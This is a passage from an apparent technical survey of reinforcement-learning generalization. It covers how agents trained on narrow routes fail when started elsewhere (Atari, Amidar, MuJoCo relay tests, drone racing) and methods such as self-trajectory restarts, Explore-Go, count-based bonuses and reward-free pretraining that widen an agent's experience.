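One result from robotics points the other way. *WCM* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. One training method did worse under unfamiliar conditions late in training, and setting all its state values to zero, so that nothing was subtracted from the returns, improved results under those conditions. The likely cause was an overfitted value network, a possibility that Suau's theorem doesn't cover. The tests also weren't designed to detect policy confounding, so they don't directly contradict the maze results.

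### The contrast with goal misgeneralization

Policy confounding is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and it will still navigate there skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such unintended goals are. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in new mazes. Object scores based on some of an agent's choices predicted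 which object it would choose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy, although training hadn't required such consistent preferences. The agent that slides across the ice in the Frozen T-Maze also walks competently to the wrong goal, so a single episode might not distinguish the two failures. But this agent has no stable preference for that goal. It has stopped using the signal, and it will choose correctly in another episode if it stays on its usual path.

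## Tests that start the agent away from its usual route

An evaluator who can choose the starting state can test for missing knowledge directly. In the example grid, this takes 29 episodes, one from each non-terminal cell. An agent that has learned only the top row, and moves left everywhere else, earns 0.656 from the usual start, which is the best possible return. It also reaches the goal from the other four starts in the top row, but from the remaining 24 cells it walks to the left-hand wall and pushes against it forever. It succeeds from 5 of 29 starts, or 17%. Its average return over all the starts is 0.141, compared with 0.697 for an agent that takes a shortest path from every cell.

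Even a few random starts would probably reveal the problem. The chance that three random starts all lie on the top row is about (5/29)³, or 0.5%.

But the result depends on how the evaluator chooses the starting cells. Suppose the agent begins in its usual cell and makes one random move before its policy takes over. Moving up or left hits the wall and moving right follows the route, so only moving down takes the agent off the top row. The same agent would then succeed 75% of the time.

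Video games and robot simulators have too many states to test them all. Many states are also hopeless, as when a robot has already tipped too far to catch itself. The main difficulty is finding starting states that are off the agent's usual route but still give it a reasonable chance of succeeding.

### Memorized action sequences in Atari games

Researchers ran into this problem in the Arcade Learning Environment, a test platform with dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The console has no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same outcome. An agent can get a high score with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on what the screen shows.

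*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, a program designed to exploit deterministic games. It stores every history of actions and screens it has been through in a tree. Because the games are deterministic, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its exact result. The program follows the best run it has found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. But it treats two histories as unrelated even if they lead to the same screen, so it can't apply what it learned in one to the other.

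To discourage memorization, researchers first varied the starting state. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before playing. With human starts, it takes over from a position a person reached. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well under both methods, because the game is deterministic after the first state. Presumably such a program needs only one memorized sequence per start. No-op starts have no effect in some games, such as Freeway.

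Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions instead, which add randomness throughout the episode. At every time step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability ς instead of executing the new one. With ς = 0.25, an action takes effect immediately three times out of four, and is two or more steps late one time in 16. The table compares scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training.

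| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's score never changed by more than 11%. But the agents in the sticky condition had also trained with sticky actions, so DQN's steady scores show that it can learn to cope with this kind of randomness. A DQN policy trained in the deterministic game might still fail when sticky actions are added. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. Agents that had memorized their games did much worse under several mild forms of randomness.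 Agents that had trained with random disturbances held up better but scored lower in the deterministic games.

Sticky actions can also fail to expose a narrow policy. An agent moving along the top row of the grid always chooses "right", so repeating its previous action changes nothing. An agent that takes the seven-move detour through the second row would be easier to expose. A quarter of the time, the environment would repeat its first move down and take it to row 3, where its table may be blank.

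Starting the agent from positions that a human player reached can take it much further from its usual route. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues took 100 starting positions for each game from a professional player's sessions and counted only the points that the agent earned after taking over. The table gives DQN's scores in four of the 49 games and those of an agent that acts at random from the same positions.

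| Game | DQN, no-op starts | Random, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Random, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 739.5 | 5.8 | 133.4 | 11.8 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 564 | 246 | 804 |
| Breakout | 401 | 1.7 | 304 | 1.6 |
| Demon Attack | 9,711 | 152 | 12,835 | 208 |

Not every change in score reflects missing knowledge. Games from human starts could last 30 minutes, including the person's part, while games from no-op starts stopped after five minutes, so agents had more time to collect points from human starts. But a late start may leave fewer points to win. In Pong, an agent can score 21 in a full game but not from a position near the end. DQN did worse than random play in seven games from human starts and in none of the 49 games from no-op starts. Differences in time and available points don't easily explain those seven results, since the random agent began in the same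 positions as DQN.

### Small changes to Amidar

Witty and colleagues studied one of these games, Amidar, in more detail. The player moves around a board of lines and earns points for crossing each line segment for the first time. Touching one of five enemies ends the episode. The researchers wrote their own version of the game that let them change the board, the enemies and the player's position separately. They trained an advanced version of DQN on it, using the current screen and the previous three as input.

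They generated off-route states in three ways, each with between 100 and 900 steps of play before the test began:

- For human starts, they used positions from games that four people had played.
- For agent swaps, they used positions from other trained agents, which had different networks or training.
- For random actions, the agent played normally and then took 10 or 20 random actions.

Each method needs a check that the new starting state lies off the agent's usual route, because two agents may play alike and random actions may cancel out.

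Witty and colleagues created unreachable states by altering the game before it began. No policy could produce these positions in a normal game, which always opens with the same board. They also trained a separate agent on each alteration to find out how well an agent could do there with practice. The last column gives that agent's reward as a share of what the original agent earned in the normal game.

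| Alteration | Reward after training on it |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else, away from enemies | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The original agent did badly in these tests. In one example from Witty and colleagues, filling in a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the change put it slightly closer to finishing the level. When they filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without crossing any segments.

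The specially trained agents show that at least four of the altered games aren't much harder than the normal one, so the original agent's failures there suggest missing knowledge. The 14% figure is strange, because removing enemies should make the game easier. Training may have gone wrong in that case, but either way the figure can't serve as a standard for the original agent.

Each of these alterations changes only one thing, so if the agent fails after an experimenter fills in one segment, the cause is clear. A human start may differ from the agent's usual states in the positions of the player and enemies and in which segments are already filled in, so an experimenter can't tell which difference caused a failure there.

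Longer training made the agent slightly worse in the altered games, even though reward in the normal game kept rising until about 50 million actions. Witty and colleagues found this by testing copies of the network saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. The difference was minimal, and the experiment covers only one game, but agents in later maze experiments also got worse off their usual route as training continued. Policy confounding could explain the maze results.

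### Relay evaluation

Agent swaps need no human players, so they are practical for tasks that people can't easily perform, such as controlling every joint of a robot. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) developed the idea into a large test they call relay evaluation. They used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which an agent has to make a robot move without falling over. The robots were a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant".

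For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 in total. The algorithms were PPO; SAC (soft actor-critic), which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied; TD3, another method for continuous actions; and a version of PPO designed to withstand small disturbances in the agent's observations.

Lan and colleagues tested each agent by having it take over from "strangers", the other agents trained on the same robot. They ran each stranger 200 times and kept the 100 runs with the highest returns. They took five states from each of these runs, none too close to the run's end. The agent under test took control in each state and passed if the robot kept going for 500 steps without falling.

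The table shows results for pairs of agents trained with the same algorithm. Only their random seeds differed.

| Robot | PPO, own runs | PPO, other PPO agents' states | SAC, own runs | SAC, other SAC agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% failed | 81.6% failed | 0.92% failed | 38.0% failed |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.78% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.85% | 56.5% | 0.37% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.63% | 2.7% |

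The failure rate could be even higher when the states came from agents trained with a different algorithm. In Humanoid, TD3 agents failed in 96.2% of the states that came from disturbance-resistant PPO agents. The disturbance-resistant agents failed in 77.0% of states from agents of the same kind. Small observation errors leave the robot close to its usual posture, so learning to resist them doesn't prepare an agent for a very different posture.

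In videos of the humanoid, each SAC agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and the postures differed between agents. An agent that took over from another may have failed because it had to move the robot into its own posture without letting it fall. Most failures came soon after the handover. When SAC agents started from other SAC agents' states, about 21% of attempts failed within 50 steps, 31% within 100 and 38% within 500.

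The simulator might have been ending runs that the agent would have saved, so Lan and colleagues let the humanoid continue past the point where the simulator would normally have stopped it. A successful run of 500 steps earns about 2,800 points. SAC still earned less than 500 points in 31% of its attempts from other SAC agents' states, so most of the falls were real failures.

Failure rates vary widely between agents, however, and SAC's average of 38.0% in Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on which agents are used as strangers. When Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC agents with random settings and used the ten best as strangers, SAC's failure rate fell to 16.6%, perhaps because some of these agents moved more slowly and were easier to take over from. A failure rate in this test, including PPO's 81.6%, therefore means little without a description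 of the strangers.

The ant has four legs and rarely falls over, so its failure rate hardly rose, even though its agents seem to have had gaps in their experience similar to those of the other robots' agents. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that different agents visited and found almost no overlap, and they report the same pattern for every robot. A test that counts only falls could also miss an ant that stays upright but moves poorly.

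### Q-values as a warning

If the agent's own Q-values fell before a failure, an operator could use them as an alarm. Results from the Amidar and relay studies seem to conflict on whether this would work. In Amidar, the network's value estimates were too high in off-route and unreachable states, while errors on the normal route were small and roughly symmetric around zero. In the relay tests, SAC agents gave lower Q-values to states where they went on to fail. The table shows average Q-values for SAC agents that took over from other SAC agents, along with the averages for states on their own runs.

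| Robot | Own states | Other agents' states, passed | Other agents' states, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Witty and colleagues compared an estimate with the return the agent actually earned from the same state, while Lan and colleagues compared estimates across states. Suppose a network gives a value of 0.7 to a route cell where the agent does earn 0.7, and 0.4 to an off-route cell where it walks into a wall and earns nothing. The off-route estimate is lower than the route estimate but still 0.4 too high.

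SAC's value estimates for many off-route states may have been too low, rather than too high. In Humanoid, agents earned about 5.5 points per step after a successful handover, compared with 5.6 in ordinary runs. Yet their Q-values were only about half as high in these states as in states from their own runs. We can't check exactly whether the estimates were too low, because the Q-values discount later rewards and the reported returns don't.

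A low Q-value is therefore only weak evidence of trouble, because the values for passed and failed states overlap a good deal. If the reported spreads describe individual states and the values are roughly normally distributed, a random failed state would have a lower Q-value than a random passed state about 81% of the time in Humanoid, 71% in Walker2d and 63% in Hopper, compared with 50% by chance. A low value may also be correct and harmless, for example near the end of a game with few points left to win.

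A normal-looking value estimate is even less informative, since the Amidar network overestimated the value of states where its agent stood still and earned almost nothing. To choose a sensible alarm threshold, an engineer would have to run the agent from many off-route states and record where it fails, which is the test the alarm was supposed to replace.

Activations inside the network may also help reveal missing knowledge. Witty and colleagues measured how far the last layer's activations in each altered game were from those in training. Reward tended to be lower where the distance was greater, and the distance was large for filled segments and new starting positions, where the agent did worst. This measure doesn't use Q-values, so it doesn't depend on whether they are too high or too low.

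### Drones trained on a single track

In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found similarly narrow policies in a harder task, drone racing, where a drone has to fly through a series of gates in order. They trained some policies on one track each and another on many tracks. At each step, the policy receives the drone's orientation and speed, its previous action, and the relative positions of the next two gates.

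They then tested the policies in simulation on 40 tracks that none of the policies had trained on, with 25 runs per track and small random changes to the starting position. A run counted as a success if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing. The single-track policies succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the policy that had trained on many tracks. Its success shows that many of the new tracks could be flown with the same information about the gates.

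Unlike relay evaluation, this test changes the task as well as the state. A policy could have learned its own track thoroughly, including every position off its usual line, and still fail on another track. Two smaller demonstrations help narrow down the cause.

In one of them, Green and colleagues added a gate to a track on which the policy had trained. The new gate lay exactly on the path that the drone already flew, so, as with the filled segment in Amidar, it made the task little or no harder. The drone cleared the gate, then became unstable and crashed. The extra gate had changed the numbers in the policy's input that describe the next two gates, so the input was unfamiliar even though the place was familiar.

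In the other demonstration, a policy trained on a track that began with a right turn flew on a second track. It turned right at the first gate, although the new track went the other way. Green and colleagues conclude that single-track policies find one sequence of states and actions that earns a high reward and, in effect, memorize it. The demonstrations fit this explanation, but they are individual examples without a reported failure rate.

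Green and colleagues also mapped the values that each policy's critic, the network that estimates returns during training, gave to positions around a gate. The single-track critic had one narrow corridor of high values. This looks like a continuous version of the grid's Q-value map, which has high values along one route and low values elsewhere. For the policy trained on many tracks, the critic gave high values to a broad region leading through the gate.

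A critic estimates the return under its own policy, so low values outside the narrow corridor would be correct if that policy would crash there. A broad region of high values wouldn't prove competence either, because a network can overestimate unfamiliar states. The 69.8% success rate on new tracks is better evidence here than the map.

A policy can also lose what it learned on other tracks. When Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks in succession, its success on each earlier track fell to zero after training moved to the next.

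### Starts from which no policy could succeed

It is unfair to count a failure from an unusual start against an agent if no policy could have succeeded from there. For example, if a humanoid is already lying on the ground when the agent takes over, we can't use the fall to judge what the agent knows.

To address this, Lan and colleagues define a state as controllable if some run with a high return passes through it and continues for at least a set number of steps afterwards. The stranger's own run started in the ordinary way and earned a high return after passing through the state, so success from there is possible. In Humanoid, the PPO strangers failed only 3.9% of the time, so hopeless states can't account for other PPO agents failing 81.6% of the time.

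This makes the test fairer, but it leaves out many states from which an agent could recover. Good agents may never visit a state where the robot has stumbled badly, even if a skilled policy could recover from it. In the grid, if ten agents all walked the top row, relay evaluation would find no failures, because every stranger would hand over in a cell on the usual route. A stranger that took the seven-move detour would reveal failures in the second row, but rows 3 to 5 would remain untested. Lan and colleagues leave open how to find more of the controllable states and how to certify that an agent can cope with all of them.

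Test starts can also come from places an earlier version of the policy reached. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where agents follow written instructions. The experimenters run a pretrained policy 100 times and note every room it reaches. After further training, they place the agent at ten random positions in each of those rooms and record how often it succeeds on the first attempt. This can test rooms the agent has stopped visiting. But reaching a room doesn't prove that the agent can complete the task from every position in it, so these starts offer a weaker guarantee than starts taken from a stranger's successful run.

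Witty and colleagues' specially trained agents offer a check for states that no ordinary run can reach. Their error measure also helps with starts from which no reward is possible, because an agent that correctly predicts it will earn nothing has made no error. In the grid we can also compare the agent's return with the best possible return from each cell, but for most larger tasks nobody knows the best possible return.

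A start can also be unfair even if some policy could succeed from it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the test may differ so much from training that no learning algorithm could do well, whatever its data and computing power. For instance, learning long division may teach an agent nothing useful for navigation. Suppose row 5 of the grid contained a hole that the agent had never encountered. Some policy would avoid the hole, but the agent could not have learned from its experience where the hole was.

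Using controllable states doesn't remove this objection, since it shows only that a different agent, with different experience, could succeed from them. The objection matters when comparing learning algorithms, because it would be wrong to blame an algorithm for lacking information it never received. It matters less to an operator who may have to hand over control to the agent in row 5, because the agent will fall into the hole whether or not the test was fair.

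## Ways to widen an agent's experience and what they cost

One way to keep the agent out of the hole in row 5 is to let it find the hole during training. Engineers can arrange this by changing where episodes start, which actions the agent takes or what reward it receives. They can also let it explore before it has a task, or reduce the number of states it has to tell apart. Each method has a drawback, usually extra steps in the environment.

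### Random opening moves

Suppose the grid agent makes ten random moves at the start of each training episode before following its usual rule. After those moves, it would be in the top row in about a third of episodes and in the bottom row, which it hardly ever reaches with ε at 0.1, in about 7%. Making the random moves consecutively helps because no greedy moves in between return the agent to its route.

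Witty and colleagues trained Amidar agents with 30 or 50 random actions at the start of each episode, which they call exploring starts. The agent trained with 50 did better than the original agent in every test. It earned almost twice as much reward from human starts and in the altered games, and when one enemy was in a different position, it did nearly as well as an agent trained on that change.

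A doubled score can still be low, though. In the example where filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, doubling it would raise it to only about a fifth of its original value. The advantage also didn't carry over reliably when the enemies moved by a new rule and the researchers retrained only the last layers of the network.

Random moves suit a game where the player can wander for a while without harm. A humanoid robot that makes 50 random movements will probably fall over, and an agent learns little from starting on the ground.

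### Restarting from the agent's own past

Lan and colleagues choose starting states more carefully. Their method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), puts the simulated robot back into states it was in earlier in training. This widens its experience because the agent's habits change as it learns, so its history includes postures it no longer uses. Training repeats these steps:

1. With probability 1 − p₀, the agent starts in the usual way and runs for up to 1,000 steps.
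2. Otherwise, the program draws a few candidates from a store of past states and starts the agent in the one with the lowest Q-value. This run is much shorter, since most failures come soon after a handover.
3. The program puts the new steps in the replay buffer. It also adds a state to the store if the rewards over the next 50 steps were among the highest in the latest batch.
4. The agent trains on the replay buffer as usual.

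The 50-step score keeps most hopeless states out of the store. The return of the whole run would work less well, because one bad exploratory action can ruin a run whose earlier states were fine. The required score rises as the agent improves, and the program then skips old states whose scores are too far below it.

A low Q-value is weak evidence that the agent will fail in a particular state, but here it only has to indicate which of a few candidates is least familiar, and it seems to do this well. In Humanoid, agents that restarted from a random stored state failed in 19.7% of other SAC agents' states. Choosing the state with the lower Q-value from two candidates reduced this to 8.5%, and choosing the lowest of five reduced it to 5.8%.

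The table compares STA with ordinary SAC and with a more obvious method, which starts many training runs from states that 16 other trained agents had visited.

| Test | SAC | SAC with 16 agents' states | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, ordinary return | 5,650 | 5,695 | 5,899 |
| Humanoid, failures from SAC agents' states | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, failures from disturbance-resistant PPO agents' states | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
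| Walker2d, failures from SAC agents' states | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper, failures from SAC agents' states | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

STA didn't reduce the ordinary return on any of the three robots. In Humanoid, it also made the failure rate vary less between agents, with the standard deviation falling from 33.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Every agent trained for three million steps, so the version with 16 other agents needed 51 million steps in total.

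Using states from only one other agent raised the failure rate in Humanoid to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's way of running. In Hopper, using states from 16 agents worked better than STA. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the robot's simplicity. It has only one leg, so 16 agents may cover most of the ways to hop.

STA can only return to states the agent has been in. If the grid agent had walked only the top row since its first episode, its store would contain only top-row states. The 50-step score also depends on frequent rewards, so a task with a single distant reward would need a different one. The program must also be able to restore a state exactly, which is easy in a simulator but hardly possible with a real robot in mid-stride.

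Extra starting states can also interfere with learning the task itself. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a method that directs an agent towards poorly visited states. The method explored a simple environment less successfully than a harder one, probably because starting elsewhere didn't help much in the simple environment and made it more difficult to learn from the usual start.

### Exploring first, then doing the task

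Visiting a new state helps little if the agent learns a wrong value from it. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using Four Rooms, a grid world where the doorway positions, start and goal vary between episodes. The agent trains on a fixed set of layouts and is then tested on new ones.

When the researchers added a small share of random moves to DQN's replay buffer, the agent did slightly better on new layouts and about the same on the training layouts. But the average error of its Q-values over all states in the training layouts went up. Bootstrapping can cause this. If the buffer contains a random step from (2, 3) down to (3, 3) and no other experience of (3, 3), the target for that step relies on an untrained estimate of the value of (3, 3).

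Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with pure exploration and then has the agent do the task from wherever it ends up. After reaching (3, 3), the agent also practises getting from there to the goal, so its value estimate for that state draws on real reward. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go had a lower value error and did better on new layouts than plain DQN or DQN with the random moves. Explore-Go changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower value error caused the better results, as Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge.

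Visiting states the agent doesn't need in one layout can help it in another. Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a cross-shaped maze that has a goal in the centre. The agent trains from four starting positions, each with its own background colour. If it always takes the best move, the colour predicts that move perfectly, and a network can rely on the colour alone. If the agent also visits the other arms against each background, the colour no longer predicts the best move. This is the same kind of false shortcut as in policy confounding, and wider experience removes it in the same way.

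The network is not guaranteed to then learn the right rule. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), notes that an agent could act correctly in every state it can reach in training and still do arbitrarily badly in the states it can't.

Explore-Go also uses up steps. Its opening phase follows a different policy, so PPO, which trains on data from its current policy, can't use those steps in the usual way. The method improved test results with PPO, SAC and several other algorithms, though mostly in tasks where the agent must reach a particular state.

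### Lasting exploration and the cliff

Leaving ε at 0.1 for the whole of training protected DQN in two of the three altered mazes. The drawback is that the best route for an agent that keeps making random moves may differ from the best route without them.

The textbook illustration is cliff walking, on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down to the goal.

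At ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff in each of the ten cells along the edge. The chance of at least one fall per crossing is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so falls lower the average return by more than 22 points per crossing. The route one row further from the cliff takes two more moves, but a fall usually requires two random moves toward the cliff in a row, which happens in less than 1% of crossings. The longer route is therefore much better for an agent that keeps exploring.

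Q-learning still settles on the edge, because its target is calculated as if the agent will take the best next action. The agent therefore keeps falling off during training. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns to keep away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Once training ends and ε is set to 0, the Q-learning agent walks the edge safely and loses only 13 points, while the Sarsa agent still takes its detour. Which policy is better depends on whether something like a gust of wind or a slipping wheel will move the agent at random when it is in use.

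Engineers can also keep the noise out of the final policy. Weltevrede and colleagues describe a method by Jiang and colleagues in which parallel copies of the agent explore at different strengths throughout training, and all contribute data. The method works only with off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, and the copies still fall during training.

### Optimistic values and bonuses for rare actions

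Random moves explore inefficiently because they ignore what the agent has already tried, and high initial Q-values do better. In the variant of the grid with a reward of 5 in the bottom left corner, suppose every entry starts at 5. An untried move k steps away then looks worth 5 × 0.9ᵏ from the start. Even at the farthest cell, nine steps away, it looks worth 1.94, well above the return of 0.656 from the top row. A greedy agent therefore can't keep following the top row while any move is still untried. After it finds the corner, which is worth 3.645 from the start, it has no reason to try moves more than three steps away.

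Starting with optimistic estimates is efficient, but it depends on knowing the scale of the rewards. If the entries started at 50, the agent would have to try every move in the grid. With a neural network, training on the route can also lower the estimates everywhere else, which removes the optimism from states the agent has never seen.

Count-based bonuses keep the incentive separate from the Q-values. The best-known rule is UCB (upper confidence bound), which Parisi, Tateo and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Visitation Value for Deep Exploration in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, write for Q-learning as

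action = argmax [Q(s, a) + κ √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))]

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. The rarer an action is, the larger its bonus, and an action with a count of zero always comes first. So the agent would soon try the three moves it had never made in (1, 5).

The rule doesn't take into account where a move leads. Suppose the original grid agent already has correct Q-values and κ is 1, a usual choice when returns lie between 0 and 1. After 100,000 visits to the start cell, it would have stepped down about 1,200 times and pushed against each of the two walls about 3,500 times. It would push against the walls more often because that wastes only one move, while stepping down wastes two. Nothing in this grid is random, so trying each of these moves once would have been enough.

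Another version adds the bonus to the reward itself:

r + α / √N(s, a)

Here α is often 0.1. The bonus now enters the target, so it can spread to earlier states. But if the Q-values start at 0, it may stop the agent from exploring at all. Suppose a greedy agent first moves left from the start cell, into the wall. With a learning rate of 1, the Q-value for "left" becomes 0.1, then 0.161, then 0.202. It eventually shrinks but stays above 0, while the Q-values for the other three actions remain at 0, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. Parisi and colleagues point out that this kind of bonus needs high initial Q-values to work.

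They also use a grid of nine cells to show what both versions miss. The agent starts at the top left. The bottom left cell gives a reward of 1, the bottom right gives 2, and the centre is a "prison" that the agent can hardly ever leave. After four episodes the agent has found only the smaller reward. It has tried every move in the start cell, but some cells nearby still have untried moves. Yet UCB makes it push against the walls of the start cell, because it has done that less often than it has moved down or right.

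Their solution is a second table, W, which estimates how much exploration lies ahead. It learns in the same way as a Q-table, with the bonus u(s, a) = √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a)) in place of the reward:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + η [u(s, a) + γ_w max W(s′, a′) − W(s, a)]

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + κ(1 − γ_w)W(s, a). If γ_w is 0, this rule is ordinary UCB. If γ_w is 0.99, the agent in the nine-cell grid moves down from the start, towards the untried moves, and avoids the prison, where it has already tried every move.

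The agent can't collect any more bonuses once it reaches the goal and the episode ends, so it would tend to stay away from the goal. Parisi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the bonus as if the agent stayed in the final state forever.

The Q-table still learns only from real rewards, so the bonuses don't distort it. Parisi and colleagues report that the method beat existing ones where rewards are rare, especially when an easily found reward draws the agent away from a better one. But the method uses tables, so an agent that sees camera images would need one of the substitutes for visit counts, with its errors.

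### Exploring before there is a task

Some methods separate exploration from the task. *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps a record of promising "cells", or groups of similar states, and the actions that led to each. The program returns to a cell by replaying those actions, then explores from there for up to 100 frames. Even random exploration from these cells worked well, without any neural network. The replay relies on a deterministic environment. This first phase produces only action sequences, like the memorized runs of the Brute, so a second phase has to train a policy that can respond to what happens.

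In reward-free pretraining, the agent learns a policy for moving through its environment before anyone specifies a reward. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods often discover many states without producing a policy that keeps visiting them. Random network distillation, for example, rewards the agent for visiting a region until the region becomes predictable, then drives the agent elsewhere. The replay buffer ends up varied, but an agent following the final policy may spend its time in one region.

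Their method, ROVER, looks for a single policy π that spreads its visits as evenly as possible. In a small environment it minimises

Σ_s d^π(s)²

where d^π(s) is the discounted share of time in state s. An agent that divides its time equally among k states scores 1/k, so five cells give 0.2 and thirty give 0.033. A perfectly even spread may be out of reach. With γ = 0.9, for example, the start cell always has a weight of at least 0.1.

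ROVER has to predict where a policy would go, but it has no data about unexplored regions. Its model predicts almost no visits there, so these regions add almost nothing to the sum and appear to carry no penalty. Fitting the model only to the latest batch of data made the policy keep swinging between new rooms and previously visited rooms that were no longer in the data. ROVER fixes this with an imaginary "sink" state that receives all the visits the model can't account for. If the sink has a share m of the visits, it adds ε²m² to the objective. Here ε is a penalty weight the engineer chooses, not the exploration rate. A low ε makes the agent explore more, and a high ε keeps it near the regions it has data on.

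In a set of connected rooms and a maze, ROVER reached every state with fewer samples than five earlier methods. When Pratticò and colleagues collected new data with the finished policy, it reached every state again with about a tenth as many samples. Pretraining takes many samples, but several later tasks in the same environment can share it. The researchers built the test environments themselves, with simple layouts and four possible moves, and they don't present ROVER as ready for larger problems.

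A policy pretrained to visit the whole grid still has no Q-values for a task it hasn't trained on. Once it starts training on a reward, the pretraining objective no longer applies, and the policy can narrow again because its Q-values influence which states it visits and therefore what data it learns from. An engineer who wants lasting competence would have to keep some exploration going during the task.

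### Fewer states to learn

An agent can treat many states as the same instead of visiting more of them. The original grid needs only two abstract states, "top row" and "anywhere else". An agent that moves right in the top row and up anywhere else takes a shortest path from all 29 cells. It needs to compare only 8 state-action pairs instead of 116, and what it learns about going up in one cell below the top row applies to the other 23.

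*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this trade-off for agents that start in different places in use than in training. An agent with too few abstract states can't represent the best policy, but one with too many will meet some in use that it never saw in training. The bound on lost return is therefore lowest at a moderate number of abstract states.

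A version of the children's game "hot and cold" shows the benefit and drawback of letting an agent use a longer history. The agent moves on an endless grid and is told only whether each move took it closer to the goal or further away. Researchers worked out the best action for every recent history that could occur within a few steps of the goal, then tested these rules from 50 steps away. Rules based on the last four moves worked best. One or two moves gave too little information about the direction of the goal, while longer histories often had no match in the stored rules, so the agent had to choose at random.

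This example used complete enumeration, so it doesn't show whether an agent could find the right abstraction by trial and error, which the paper leaves to future work. A wrong abstraction can be worse than none. The two-state version fails in the variant with the reward of 5, where the agent should move left from most cells but down in the first column. Training on a narrow route can also produce a bad abstraction, as it did when the top-row network ignored the row. Even with abstraction, an agent still needs varied experience, since one that has never left the top row has no experience of "anywhere else".

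### How much coverage is worth buying

An agent that can start anywhere in the example grid can cover every state-action pair in 116 tries, but a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has about four million pairs. If moves have random results and each pair needs 25 visits, full coverage takes about 100 million steps, plus the steps needed to reach each cell.

Covering only the area near the route means visiting far fewer cells. If the route in the large grid runs along two sides, the band within ten cells of it contains 21,879 cells, or 2.2% of the total. Covering that band is probably enough for an agent that always starts in the same place and gets pushed off course by a few cells at most.

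The paper on abstract states gives a bound that helps to decide when to stop. If a policy is nearly optimal in all the states it knows, the return it loses is at most roughly

d(unknown) × V_max / (1 − γ)

where d(unknown) is the share of time the agent spends in states it doesn't know, and V_max is the highest possible value. Like the earlier bound for rarely visited states, this one depends on how much time the agent will spend in unknown states, not on how many there are. A robot that takes over from human operators may start almost anywhere, so a narrow band isn't enough for it. STA's remaining 25.2% failure rate in states from disturbance-resistant agents suggests how hard it is to prepare for every predecessor.

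The bound also assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally in the states it knows, and exploring near the route can't guarantee that. In the variant, an agent that explored only rows 1 and 2 would recover from any small slip but never find the 5 in the corner. The agent must either explore far from its current route to look for a better one, or use optimistic value estimates that justify ending the search.

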